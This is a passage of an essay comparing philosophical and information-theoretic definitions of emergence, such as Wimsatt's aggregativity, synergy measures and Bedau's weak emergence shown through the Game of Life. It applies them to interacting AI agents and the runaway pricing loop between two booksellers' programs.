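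The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt starts from the other end. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, asks when a whole really is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and counts every other case as emergent. A property of a system is a mere aggregate if it meets four conditions, which the online note *wimsatts framework emergence as what reduction leaves behind* lists by name:

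- **Intersubstitution.** The property stays the same when equivalent parts change places.
- **Size scaling.** Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its character.
- **Reaggregation.** The property survives when someone takes the system apart and puts it back together.
- **Linearity.** Each part makes its own contribution, and the parts neither boost nor suppress one another.

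Mass meets all four conditions. A pile of bricks weighs the same however the bricks are arranged, and half the pile weighs less but still has weight. Most properties fail at least one condition, and Wimsatt counts any such failure as emergence. His central example is an electronic oscillator made of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor joined to a voltage source in a closed circuit. None of the components does anything like oscillating by itself, but an engineer can calculate the frequency and amplitude from their properties. Wimsatt says that this is intuitively a case of emergence, and that a definition that ties emergence to irreducibility has to exclude it.

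Wimsatt's conditions also clarify the dispute over whether the booksellers' loop is "just multiplication". He allows parts to be combined by multiplication as well as addition, so the combined growth factor, 0.9983 × 1.270589, behaves much like an aggregate. It is the same whichever seller goes first, and a third seller who joined the ring would multiply in another factor. The runaway, however, depends on which program reads which price. People who call the loop mere multiplication are right about the factor, but the factor has no effect until somebody closes the loop, just as the oscillator's components need a closed circuit.

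Wimsatt took the idea of aggregates from the biologist Richard Levins, who distinguished three kinds of system. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as an average. In a composed system, such as a circuit, the arrangement of the parts matters, but an engineer can still learn everything about each part by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together and may not be clearly separable. The two pricing programs form a composed system, so a few trials of each are enough to find both multipliers. Agents that have learned from each other are closer to an evolved system, and testing them in isolation reveals less.

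De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, offer a more detailed definition for people who build multi-agent systems. A system exhibits emergence when interactions between its parts produce, over time, coherent results at the macro level that are novel with respect to those parts. They note that some writers use "novel" to mean unpredictable, which would make the definition depend on the observer. They use it to mean that no individual part explicitly represents the global behaviour, which an engineer can check by reading the code. Neither bookseller's program contains anything about a price that rises without limit, so the rise is novel even if someone could easily have predicted it.

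They also list characteristics that the literature associates with emergence. The parts must interact rather than just run in parallel. Control is decentralised, so no single part directs the whole. The parts and the whole also influence each other, as when ants create a trail that then guides them. The booksellers' loop has all of these characteristics but lacks robustness, which is also on the list, because the price stops climbing as soon as either seller drops out, whereas a flock survives the loss of a bird.

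Decentralised control matters more for current AI systems. If a lead agent plans a search and assigns the parts to other agents, as in Anthropic's research product, a result that follows the plan is not emergent by this standard, because one part of the system has a plan of the whole. The agents that used a shared software store as a message board in July 2026 had no manager. The reader of Newport's post who stressed that fact was defending the word "emergent" on much the same grounds as De Wolf and Holvoet. That defence does not depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the behaviour.

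### Measuring what only the group carries

Information theory can measure how much a whole is "more than the sum of the parts". For example, suppose two fair coins, X₁ and X₂, are tossed, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Someone who sees only X₁ still has an even chance of guessing Y, so X₁ alone carries 0 bits of information about Y. The same is true of X₂. Someone who sees both coins knows Y for certain, so the pair carries 1 bit, which is 1 bit more than the sum for the separate coins.

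Information that several sources carry only jointly is called synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to separate it from the rest. For two sources, the total information about an outcome has four parts:

total = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

The redundant part is what either source would reveal on its own. The information in X₁ alone is the redundant part plus what is unique to X₁, and likewise for X₂. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to fix one part by convention. A common choice sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts. With that choice, four simple rules come out as follows:

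| Rule for Y | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X₁, and X₂ is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X₁ and X₂ always match, and Y copies them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y is 1 if at least one of two separate coins is 1 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 |
| Y is 1 if two separate coins differ (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Synergy measures how much information about Y an observer loses by looking at the parts one at a time. It doesn't measure unpredictability, because it ranges from none to complete across the rows, even though someone who knows the rule and both inputs can predict Y perfectly in every row.

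The booksellers fit the third row. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each seller uses profnath's rule or bordeebook's. The price then keeps rising unless both sellers undercut. Together, the two choices provide 0.811 bits of information about the outcome, of which 0.5 bits are synergy. In April 2011, however, neither multiplier varied, so there was no uncertainty to remove and every entry would be 0. The measure describes a range of possible systems or a series of changing states, and someone has to choose which. Riedl and Rosas also acknowledge that the theory does not settle what counts as a part, which outcome and timescale to use, or how to measure redundancy. Given those choices, they propose that behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

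Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied such measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent chose a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's numbers and did not know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and probably overshoots, so a group does better when its members react differently from one another.

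Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. Some agents received only the rules of the game, some also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits, and some received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources, so one of the tests used a simpler score. If V is the group's error (its total minus the target) and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses,

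score = information in V about the next V − sum of the information in each X about the next V

A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the ten agents' separate contributions do. Unpredictability counts against emergence here, unlike in Broad's definition, because a group whose next error was completely unpredictable would score zero. The score can also miss real synergy. If all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, which can push the score below zero.

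After correction for bias, scores were typically above zero under all three sets of instructions, and a separate test on pairs of agents also found synergy. This evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the simpler score, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce, so that score is a poor guide to which groups had synergy.

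Groups could also show synergy without coordinating usefully. Those with the plain instructions had strong synergy but little alignment. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when agents had to think about the others, and even then a third agent's guesses added almost nothing to what the best pair predicted. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, which makes sense because the game requires members to share an aim and react differently. Riedl cautions that the results come from one task, and that synergy and success develop together, so it is hard to tell which causes which.

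### Degrees of predictability

Fromm's classification includes predictability but lets it vary among emergent behaviours. He sorts them into four types, mainly by feedback, meaning how the state of the whole affects the parts. The most predictable type includes a clock telling the time. Fromm counts this as emergent, although a watchmaker planned it, because the assembled mechanism can tell the time and no single gear can. The least predictable type consists of new levels of organisation that nobody could derive from the level below.

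Twenty years later, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov used the four types in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) to ask which groups of AI agents could harm large parts of society. The examples below come from both works.

| Type | Feedback from whole to parts | Predictability | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Nominal | none | predictable | a clock's function, the pressure of a gas |
| II. Weak | one kind, reinforcing or dampening | predictable in principle, though not in every detail | language models that train on web text written by earlier models |
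| III. Multiple | several loops at once | chaotic or not predictable | echo chambers on social media |
| IV. Strong | all of these, across systems | not predictable even in principle | life, culture |

Darius and colleagues set aside Type I, because engineers can specify and test fixed components in advance, and Type IV, because they know of no multi-agent system that shows it. They look for risk in Types II and III. Within Type II, they mainly suspect feedback that only reinforces. If models train on uncurated web pages that contain other models' mistakes, they produce more mistakes, which end up on more web pages. People who correct the pages before training supply the dampening feedback that keeps quality stable. Darius and colleagues consider purely reinforcing feedback dangerous even though Fromm grades it as predictable in principle.

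The boundary between Type I and Type II is less firm than it looks in the table. Fromm puts chain reactions in Type I, as feedback that passes from one part to the next without involving the whole. Darius and colleagues give a nuclear chain reaction as their example of unstable Type II. The booksellers' loop could also be classed as either. Each program responds to one other program, which is feedback between parts, but with only two sellers the rival's price is also most of the system's state. The loop would be left out of the risk analysis as Type I, but would be a main concern as Type II. It is clearly a hazard, so anyone using the classification to screen systems should look for reinforcing feedback regardless of type.

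### Do these definitions let in too much?

The usual objection to these definitions is that they count almost everything as emergent. Bedau calls breadth the "greatest weakness" of nominal emergence, which applies to both circles and ant colonies. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* makes the related objection that nominal emergence states the problem of relating micro and macro levels without hinting at a solution. Wimsatt's approach can also be criticised as too broad, because nearly all the properties he recognises as true aggregates are conserved physical quantities such as mass. If all other properties of systems are emergent, a tester learns very little from being told that a group of agents has emergent behaviour.

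Wimsatt accepts that the definition is broad. He cares much less about the label "emergent" than about which of the four conditions fails and how badly. This information is useful for testing. If a group's error rate changes when two identical agents swap places, the order of turns or the pattern of who reads whom deserves attention. If it changes abruptly when a twentieth agent joins, trials with five agents were too small to show this.

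Other researchers narrow the definition. De Wolf and Holvoet require interaction over time, which excludes circles, and decentralised control, which excludes centrally planned results. Riedl and Rosas exclude groups whose members only duplicate one another's information. Butterfield, in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, requires behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, and argues that such behaviour may still be fully deducible from the parts. For a group of agents, an obvious comparison is the single-agent baseline, which is how each agent behaves when it does the same task alone. The booksellers' loop is novel against that baseline. It is also robust, because the price climbs for any two multipliers whose product exceeds 1. A result that disappeared when a multiplier changed in the fourth decimal place would not be robust.

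*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) reintroduces the observer by making emergence depend on what an observer sees and knows of the system. This excludes many behaviours, but people can then disagree about whether a behaviour is emergent because they see or know different things. Bedau tries to avoid this problem with his definition of weak emergence, which still requires the behaviour to follow from the parts but adds a condition on how hard it must be to derive, whoever attempts it.

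## Weak emergence and prediction by simulation

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) begins with two features that examples of emergence appear to share. The whole depends on its parts, as a tornado consists only of air and water molecules. The whole also seems autonomous, because the tornado has its own pattern of behaviour that a list of its molecules would not reveal. Bedau calls these the two hallmarks of emergence and concedes that both are vague. In a later paper, Bedau compares asserting them together to calling something both transparent and opaque. A definition therefore has to specify kinds of dependence and autonomy that one thing can have together. Nominal emergence does this easily, because the only autonomy it requires is that the whole have a kind of property that its parts cannot have.

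Strong emergence requires much more. A strongly emergent property cannot change unless something in the parts changes, but it has causal powers that do not reduce to theirs, and it acts on the parts directly. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Bedau thinks such powers are possible but "uncomfortably like magic", since by definition they cannot come from anything the parts do. He also noticed that philosophers seeking scientific evidence for such powers kept citing the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, most about 25 years old by 1997. Computer programs are poor candidates because a program's code, inputs and random draws determine everything it does.

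Weak emergence lies between the two. The behaviour of the whole comes entirely from the parts, but the interactions are so tangled that it has no simple explanation. (The term has a second meaning. *Varieties of Emergence* applies it to truths about a whole that are unexpected given the principles that govern its parts, which is closer to the definitions based on surprise.) Bedau's definition, in its later form, is:

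A property P of a system S is weakly emergent if S's parts cannot have that kind of property, and P can be derived from the micro facts about S, but only by simulation.

Bedau states this for what he calls locally reducible systems. In such a system, every larger thing is just an arrangement of the parts, and an explicit rule gives each part's next state from its present state and the states of its neighbours. The micro facts are that rule, the state and position of every part, any arrivals in or departures from the system, and the outcomes of any chance events. Simulating the system means applying the rule to every part repeatedly, each time to the previous result, until the moment of interest. The alternative is a shortcut, such as a formula that gives the state at a distant time without the states in between.

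### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. All the cells change together, one step at a time, by two rules:

- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

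Here are three small starting patterns, with # for a living cell:

```
block     blinker     R-pentomino

 ##          #            ##
 ##          #           ##
             #            #
```

Each cell of the block has three living neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell next to the block has more than two living neighbours, so no new cells come alive. The block therefore never changes, and this short argument covers every future step.

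In the blinker, a vertical strip of three living cells, the top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each and die. The middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells to its left and right have three each and come alive. The strip becomes horizontal, and by the same reasoning the next step makes it vertical again. It will therefore be vertical after any even number of steps, including step 1,000,000.

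The R-pentomino has only one more cell than the block, but no such argument is known for it. Over its first four steps the number of living cells goes from 5 to 6, 7, 9 and 8. It then spreads irregularly, leaving debris and throwing off gliders, which are five-cell patterns that reappear one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Some patterns grow for ever, such as a "glider gun" that fires a new glider every 46 steps, but the R-pentomino stops growing. After 1,103 steps it has settled into patterns that stay put or blink, in an area of 51 by 109 cells, apart from the gliders that have moved away. Bedau knows of no way to find this out except by running the pattern, so he counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

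Bedau imagines a calculator that never makes a mistake and works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Even this calculator would have to go through all 1,103 steps to get the answer, though it would finish almost at once. So would Broad's archangel, who can do any calculation. Nothing in the Game of Life is emergent by Broad's definition, because the archangel can deduce all of it. Much of it is still weakly emergent, because the archangel would have to deduce it step by step.

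Small changes to the rules show that simple local rules do not always produce weak emergence:

| Version | A living cell survives with | A dead cell comes alive with | What happens | Exact future needs simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Life | any number of living neighbours | any number | every cell is alive after one step | no |
| Spreading Life | any number | at least 1 | living squares grow by one cell in every direction at each step | no |
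| 3-3 Life | exactly 3 | exactly 3 | collapses quickly to a few still or blinking patterns | yes |
| 2-2 Life | exactly 2 | exactly 2 | an irregular "slime" spreads without end from almost any start | yes |
| Game of Life | 2 or 3 | exactly 3 | no typical outcome | yes |

### What can be foreseen without a shortcut

The booksellers' runaway price does not meet Bedau's definition of weak emergence, because it has a closed formula. A person could also work the price out round by round, but the definition covers only behaviour that has to be worked out that way.

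Whether prediction requires simulation can depend on the property being predicted, even within one system. Amazon's prices are in whole cents, so each program presumably rounded its result before the other one read it. The formula ignores this rounding, so over 51 rounds from $134.97 its result could be off by up to about $7,800, on a price of nearly $25 million. Predicting the price to the cent apparently requires computing every round, but predicting whether the book will pass a million dollars does not.

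Weakly emergent outcomes can still be foreseen, for example by running a simulation before the real system reaches them. Someone who ran the R-pentomino last week can say with certainty what it will do today. Bedau acknowledges that this does not strictly fit definitions like Broad's, which require an emergent outcome to be unpredictable even in principle. He thinks he keeps their spirit, because the forecaster has to observe the whole process first, and he allows that some people would not call that a prediction.

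To predict what a system will do, a simulation has to run faster than the system or start earlier. It also needs every outside event as an input, and for an open system nobody knows all of these in advance. A company can simulate a group of agents from start to finish, but the simulation will not include the messages that customers send next month.

Forecasters can also generalise from earlier runs. Bedau asks whether a random starting pattern in the Game of Life will produce a glider within 100 steps that then lasts for at least 12. In one of his examples a glider was emerging by step 26, and in another none had appeared by step 115. Usually nobody can tell by inspecting the starting pattern. But forecasters who run many random patterns will find that most produce gliders, and can estimate the probability as accurately as they like.

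Researchers correctly predicted the general course of the dynamics in a model by Norman Packard, even though Bedau classes those dynamics as weakly emergent. In the model, agents search a grid for resources, reproduce if they find enough, and pass on their search strategies with random mutations. Early experiments used fixed mutation rates. At rates well below a band between about 0.001 and 0.01, the population tended to get stuck on one strategy, and at rates well above it the strategies kept changing in a disorderly way. Populations did best near the transition between the two. The researchers therefore expected that if each agent carried its own mutation rate as a gene, evolution would move the rates into that band, and it did. In one run they scrambled every agent's strategy at step 333,333. The population became worse at finding resources and its mutation rates rose sharply, but both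 later returned to their earlier levels.

The general outcome of a weakly emergent system can sometimes be predicted even when the details can't. After watching a few runs of 2-2 Life, an observer can predict that slime, a random-looking mix of live and dead cells, will spread from the next starting pattern, but not which cells will be alive at step 500. In the Game of Life, even the general outcome can't be predicted this way, because changing a single cell can change it completely. Bedau nonetheless classes the exact behaviour of both systems as weakly emergent. An engineer who knows only that a group's behaviour is weakly emergent therefore knows that no formula will replace a trial run, but not whether one run will be a good guide to the next.

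### What mathematicians have proved

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its future state with essentially less work than the system itself does, so the work of forecasting grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecaster looks. Bedau treats computational irreducibility as another name for weak emergence. Computer scientists have proved several results about it, but these show less than people often think.

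Conway proved that the Game of Life can carry out any computation. Streams of gliders act as signals, and collisions between them act as logic gates, so for any program there is a starting pattern that runs it. So no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down. Such an algorithm could also determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

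This theorem is about all patterns taken together, so it does not show whether a particular pattern, such as the R-pentomino, has a shortcut. It also limits simulation, which is itself an algorithm. If a pattern has not settled after a billion steps, the simulation cannot show whether it will settle later. For some patterns, then, even simulation, which Bedau's definition relies on when there is no shortcut, never gives an answer.

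Another theorem concerns predicting a system's state at a given time, which simulation can always do. *Emergence Made Ontological?* (Huneman, 2008) takes it from Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, who studied a collection of simple machines that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. A global rule sets the signal according to how many machines are in each state, much as traders might all respond to an index that their own trades determine. Some rules treat all the states alike, for example by sending a 0 when every state has equally many machines in it. For these, a computer can find the state at time T quickly, even if T is enormous. Other rules single out particular states, and for these the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

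To conclude from this proof that nobody can predict these systems quickly, one must also assume that some problems in PSPACE have no quick solution. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, but it was unproved when Huneman wrote. Huneman argues that the assumption is not crucial because a related class, NP, is strictly smaller than PSPACE, but that was also only a conjecture. Even with the assumption, the theorem shows only that no quick method works in every case, so a particular system may still be easy to predict. Buss and colleagues were suitably careful, writing that "there seems to be no better prediction method other than simulation".

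Wolfram's boldest claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is unproven. As Thorén and Gerlee (2010) describe it in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, the principle holds that every natural process that is not obviously simple is a computation of the same sophistication, and is therefore irreducible. This would include brains, ant colonies and the weather. If the principle is true, shortcuts for predicting a system's behaviour without simulating it are rare everywhere. The known proofs of irreducibility cover only systems that someone can set up to perform arbitrary computations, and only some of their starting states.

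Bedau acknowledges that he has no proof that the R-pentomino lacks a shortcut, and that there may be no such proof. He relies on experience, since many people have studied these patterns without finding a shortcut. This is reasonable evidence, but in practice "weakly emergent" then usually means that nobody knows of a shortcut.

### Where a simulation ends and a shortcut begins

The definition is only as clear as the difference between simulating and taking a shortcut, and deriving the R-pentomino's behaviour requires both. A simulation can follow the pattern to step 1,103, but no simulation can show that it will stay settled, because a run covers only a finite number of steps. Showing that it stays settled requires short proofs like the ones above, which establish that a block never changes and that a blinker only alternates. If a weakly emergent property had to follow from simulation alone,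 Bedau's favourite example would not qualify. His definition still works if it means that every derivation must include a simulation, possibly alongside other reasoning.

People can also disagree about what the parts are. Someone could divide a system into two halves, find a formula for each, and call the combined calculation a simulation with two parts. Bedau replies that weak emergence is always relative to a choice of levels, and that the right choice is usually obvious, as it is with the cells in the Game of Life. The choice is less obvious for AI agents, where the part could be an agent, a single request to a language model, or one of the numbers inside the model. Baumann and Starnini forecast the spread of posts from measured rates at which agents share them. Those rates leave out everything that happens inside the language model, so the forecast is a much bigger shortcut if the parts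 are the model's numbers than if they are agents.

If R-pentominoes always stop growing, and a pattern is an R-pentomino, it follows without simulation that the pattern will stop growing. Bedau excludes this valid argument because a derivation has to start from the micro facts, and the premise about R-pentominoes is a generalisation learned from earlier runs. A forecaster can still use that generalisation, or anything else that is true, so a weakly emergent outcome can be easy to foresee.

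Thorén and Gerlee raise a harder version of this problem. Systems that people call emergent usually have regularities at the macro level. Once a glider is moving across empty space, anyone can predict where it will be in 4,000 steps. Someone who knows whether an ant is a queen or a soldier can say roughly what it will do, without knowing its anatomy. These regularities look like the shortcuts that the definition excludes. If they count as shortcuts, only systems without any macro-level structure are weakly emergent, and those are the least interesting.

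Thorén and Gerlee also suggest solving this problem by treating the regularities themselves as what emerges. A regularity would then be emergent if no one could derive it from the rules for single cells without simulation. This works well for the slime in 2-2 Life, which people discovered by watching it, but less well for the glider, because working through four steps on paper is enough to establish its motion for all time.

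Which systems count as weakly emergent depends on how accurate a shortcut has to be. Thorén and Gerlee note that if only perfect predictions count, weak emergence covers a wide range of systems, both structured and chaotic. (In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.) If good statistical predictions also count, the structured systems no longer qualify, and mostly chaotic ones remain. Bedau requires exact predictions, which keeps the definition broad but makes it less useful to a safety engineer, who can often manage with a forecast that is right 99% of the time.

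Bedau accepts that weak emergence has no single sharp boundary. In his central case, a property can be derived only by simulation, even in principle, and the simulation is finite and practicable. In a slightly weaker case, a shortcut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice. In a slightly stronger one, the simulation would be impracticable or endless. Paul Hovda has proposed measuring the amount of weak emergence by how much simulation is needed to derive the property. On this scale, the R-pentomino, which takes 1,103 steps to settle, would rank above a pattern that settles after ten, which seems right.

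### A fact about the world or about our methods

Bedau holds that weak emergence is a fact about the world, not about what people can work out, because it depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a formula for the R-pentomino's behaviour tomorrow, that behaviour would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. On Hempel and Oppenheim's view, by contrast, a property can stop being emergent as theories improve.

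Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, considers three reasons to doubt that weak emergence exists outside the mind: that only irreducible downward causation would make emergence real, that people call something emergent only because they don't yet know a better explanation, and that an explanation is complex only for beings like us. He answers that weak emergence is a particular kind of complicated pattern in the network of causes, which exists whether or not anyone is trying to explain it. Huneman likewise compares the absence of a shortcut to a truth of mathematics, which doesn't depend on anyone's abilities.

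The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that if the whole reduces to its parts, as Bedau says it does, then a statement about how hard it is to derive the whole from its parts is only about knowledge. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, replies that some limits on knowledge have their source in the world. For example, Georg Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers so that none is left over, and his proof applies to every possible mathematician, however hard they try. Berenstain also quotes a comparison with irrational numbers by another philosopher, Baker. The textbook definition calls a number irrational if it cannot be expressed as a ratio of two whole numbers, which describes the number even though expressing it is something people do.

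These comparisons give good reason to think that weak emergence is objective, meaning that it doesn't vary between observers. They don't fully answer Wilson, because a property can be objective without being anything over and above the parts, and Bedau never claims that weak emergence is anything more. The typical example is also less well established than the comparisons suggest. Cantor had a proof, and mathematicians have proved that particular numbers are irrational, but nobody has proved that the R-pentomino has no shortcut. Belief that it has none therefore still depends on how hard people have looked, even though whether one exists is a fact about the world.

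### Complexity and randomness

Thorén and Gerlee also suspect that weak emergence is just complexity under another name. Bedau attributes the absence of a shortcut to the complexity of the interactions, and researchers already have several measures of complexity, some based on how much information an observer needs to make the best possible predictions. If those measures fully capture weak emergence, the word "emergent" is redundant. Thorén and Gerlee also see an advantage in the connection, since it could let researchers measure how emergent a system is.

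Suppose the cells of a grid start in one random arrangement and end in another after 1,000 steps. If the only way to find the final arrangement is to run the rules, it can count as weakly emergent even though it is patternless noise. Berenstain proposes the extra condition that the final state must be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell. A chessboard pattern on a grid of 100 by 100 cells meets this condition because one sentence describes it, but a typical random arrangement doesn't, because nothing much shorter than a list of all 10,000 cells will reproduce it.

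Huneman deals with the same problem by applying the word "emergent" to processes instead of patterns. He describes a row of alternating black and white cells that all flip at every step. The row has an obvious pattern that no single cell has, but anyone can give its state at step n by checking whether n is odd or even, so it isn't emergent. A similar blinking pattern can also arise at the end of a long simulation in which agents imitate their more successful neighbours and gradually settle on local norms. Huneman counts that case as emergent because the pattern can be reached only through the process. To exclude noise, he looks for processes that contain regular regions and moving boundaries between them, which software can detect automatically.

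Huneman's approach suits multi-agent systems better. Two groups of agents can end up with the same division of labour, one because a programmer assigned the roles and the other because the agents gradually adopted them. A description of the final arrangement would be equally short for both. The groups differ in how they reached it, which also determines whether a forecaster could have predicted the result without simulating the intermediate steps.

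### Is there a mystery gap?

Berenstain mentions Joshua Epstein's charge that emergentists want to keep a "mystery gap" between the micro and macro levels. In the 1999 version of his essay on agent-based models, Epstein (1999) makes this charge against the classical emergentists of the 1920s, such as Samuel Alexander, who held that emergent qualities cannot be explained. He does not aim it at Bedau, and Berenstain presents it as a description of strong emergence. Weak emergence leaves no such gap, because the simulation that Bedau requires is a complete step-by-step account of how the parts produce the whole.

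Epstein's other argument, that whatever a simulation generates is deducible, does bear on Bedau's definition. Huneman presents it as a dilemma in which either nothing a simulation produces is emergent or everything is. He replies that "deducible" has two meanings. In the first, a result is deducible if simulating the agents' actions produces it, which is true of every simulation result. In the second, a result is deducible only if someone can work out a later state of the system from an earlier one without simulating those actions. Weak emergence rules out only the second kind of deduction. Since only some simulations allow that kind, only some results are weakly emergent.

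A milder objection remains, because a step-by-step derivation can contain too much detail for anyone to survey, as Bedau admits. Someone who has run the simulation may therefore know exactly what will happen but not why. In his later paper, Bedau responds by distinguishing two kinds of weak emergence. In the first kind, an irregular mess of cells might happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders in a row. The only explanation is the full history of those cells, which gives no reason to expect a seventh glider. In the second kind, a glider gun emits the same six gliders, and a better explanation is that guns always fire at regular intervals. This explanation would still hold if many of the individual cells had been different, as long as they formed a gun of that type.

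Bedau's everyday example is a transit strike that makes a whole office late for work. Someone could in principle trace which cars held up each of the others. But the strike had pushed traffic density above a critical level, so everyone would have been late even with a different set of cars. A commuter who knows about the critical density can predict the jam the night before without simulating individual cars.

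## Does being foreseeable stop a behaviour from being emergent?

A commuter who correctly predicts tomorrow's traffic jam has predicted something that no single car does. The case for calling the jam emergent anyway has four steps:

1. A behaviour is emergent if it arises from interaction between agents and belongs to no agent alone.
2. Whether a behaviour arises in this way is a fact about the system.
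3. Whether a behaviour is foreseeable depends also on who is predicting, what they know and how much effort they can spend.
4. So neither settles the other. A behaviour can be emergent and foreseeable, and it can be unforeseen without being emergent.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 1. Anyone who takes "emergent" to mean "unexpected" or "derivable only by simulation" will reject it but can still accept premises 2 and 3.

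The argument also has a gap, because premises 2 and 3 show that the two properties depend on different things, but not that they are independent. For example, whether it is raining depends on the weather, and whether somebody knows it is raining also depends on that person, but nobody can know it is raining when it isn't. To close the gap, the argument needs actual cases of each combination of the two properties.

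The booksellers' loop came from the interaction of their two programs, and at least anyone who knew both pricing rules could have foreseen it. The sellers apparently did not. Behaviour that doesn't depend on interaction can also be foreseeable or unforeseeable. Anybody can foresee that profnath's program, acting alone, will slightly undercut whatever price it reads. But suppose bordeebook's program has a bug that drops the decimal point when it posts a price. With profnath's price at $106.23, the program correctly calculates $134.97 and then lists the book at $13,497. An owner who bought the program and can't read its code has no way to foresee this. Profnath's program doesn't cause the error, which would occur even if the rival price never changed. Whether a behaviour is foreseeable therefore doesn't determine whether interaction produced it, or vice versa.

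The bug also shows why the question has to be about a particular behaviour and not a whole incident. The bug alone is enough to produce bordeebook's absurd price of $13,497. Profnath's program has no bug, but once it reads that price it will charge $13,474.06 for its own copy, because the two programs are linked.

Premise 3 holds for foreseeability in the ordinary sense. It fails for Broad's archangel, a predictor without limits, because what the archangel could foresee depends only on the facts about the system. But the archangel could foresee everything that programs do, including bugs, so this exception does not help distinguish emergent behaviour from other behaviour.

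### The first time and the second

Ferris supports premise 1 with the example of someone who builds the same system twice. The first time, the system has a property nobody expected. If emergence means the unexpected, this property is emergent. When the builder assembles a second system and sees the same property, they should have expected it, so by that definition it is no longer emergent, although nothing about the assembly has changed. Ferris calls this "a creeping boundary". He adds that the point may come up in legal claims where a developer has caused or allowed a bad outcome that followed a known pattern.

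The booksellers came close to running this experiment. If profnath's program had resumed, a second climb would have begun, and Eisen would have expected every step of it. Even on a single day late in the first climb, the same price would have been emergent for the sellers but not for Eisen.

Ferris sets two requirements for a useful definition: it should always cover the same range of cases, and it should not imply that those cases are good or bad. The second requirement rules out using "emergence" to mean nasty surprises, as some engineers do. One party may want an outcome that another dreads, even though the assembly of components is the same for both. Engineers also build systems to do things the components cannot, and a word reserved for mishaps would exclude those intended results. Ferris's own definition meets both requirements because it does not depend on what anyone expected or wanted.

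The first requirement is too strict as a general rule for definitions. "Unsolved problem" and "undiscovered species" are useful terms even though they cover fewer cases as people learn more, and Hempel and Oppenheim wanted "emergent" to work the same way. Ferris has a better case if his point is about vocabulary. English already has "unexpected", "surprising" and "unforeseen", and if "emergent" means the same thing, engineers still need a word for what the assembly does and the components don't.

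The argument also doesn't rule out some rival definitions. Broad's and Bedau's definitions each classify the first and second systems the same way, and neither mentions good or bad. People have to choose between these definitions and premise 1 based on what they want the label "emergent" for.

### How the definitions judge five cases

The surprise column in the table below uses the test of Ronald and colleagues, in which the observer knows the design. Under Broad's criterion, the entry in every row would be "no".

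| Case | Surprise to an informed observer | Interaction between the parts | Derivable only by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookseller loop | No, once the observer has multiplied the two factors | Yes | No, a formula gives the price |
| Schelling's model | At first, but not once clustering is familiar | Yes | Yes for the exact map of a large model, as far as anyone knows |
| R-pentomino | Yes, and it lasts | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
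| XOR pair | No | Definitions differ | No |
| Bug in a single agent | No, unless "emergent" just means "unexpected" | No | No |

The R-pentomino gets the same answer in all three columns, which may be why writers with quite different definitions are happy to use the Game of Life as their example. Their disagreement only becomes visible with a case like the bookseller loop, which arises entirely from interaction but can be predicted with one multiplication.

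Schelling's model has a mixed result in the surprise column because an experienced observer can foresee the clusters but not the exact map. Both the clusters and the map are emergent under premise 1.

The XOR pair is a difficult case because it meets only one of the two conditions in premise 1. The result belongs to neither coin alone, but the coins do not affect each other, and a rule applied from outside combines them. The pair has the highest synergy possible for a pair on the measure that Riedl and Rosas describe, but De Wolf and Holvoet would exclude it because they require the parts to interact. A strict reading of premise 1 also excludes it. If two AI agents separately approve or reject a payment, and a program raises a flag when they disagree, the flag depends jointly on both agents even though neither has influenced the other. A high synergy score therefore does not by itself prove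 that agents interacted.

### Who decides what the parts are?

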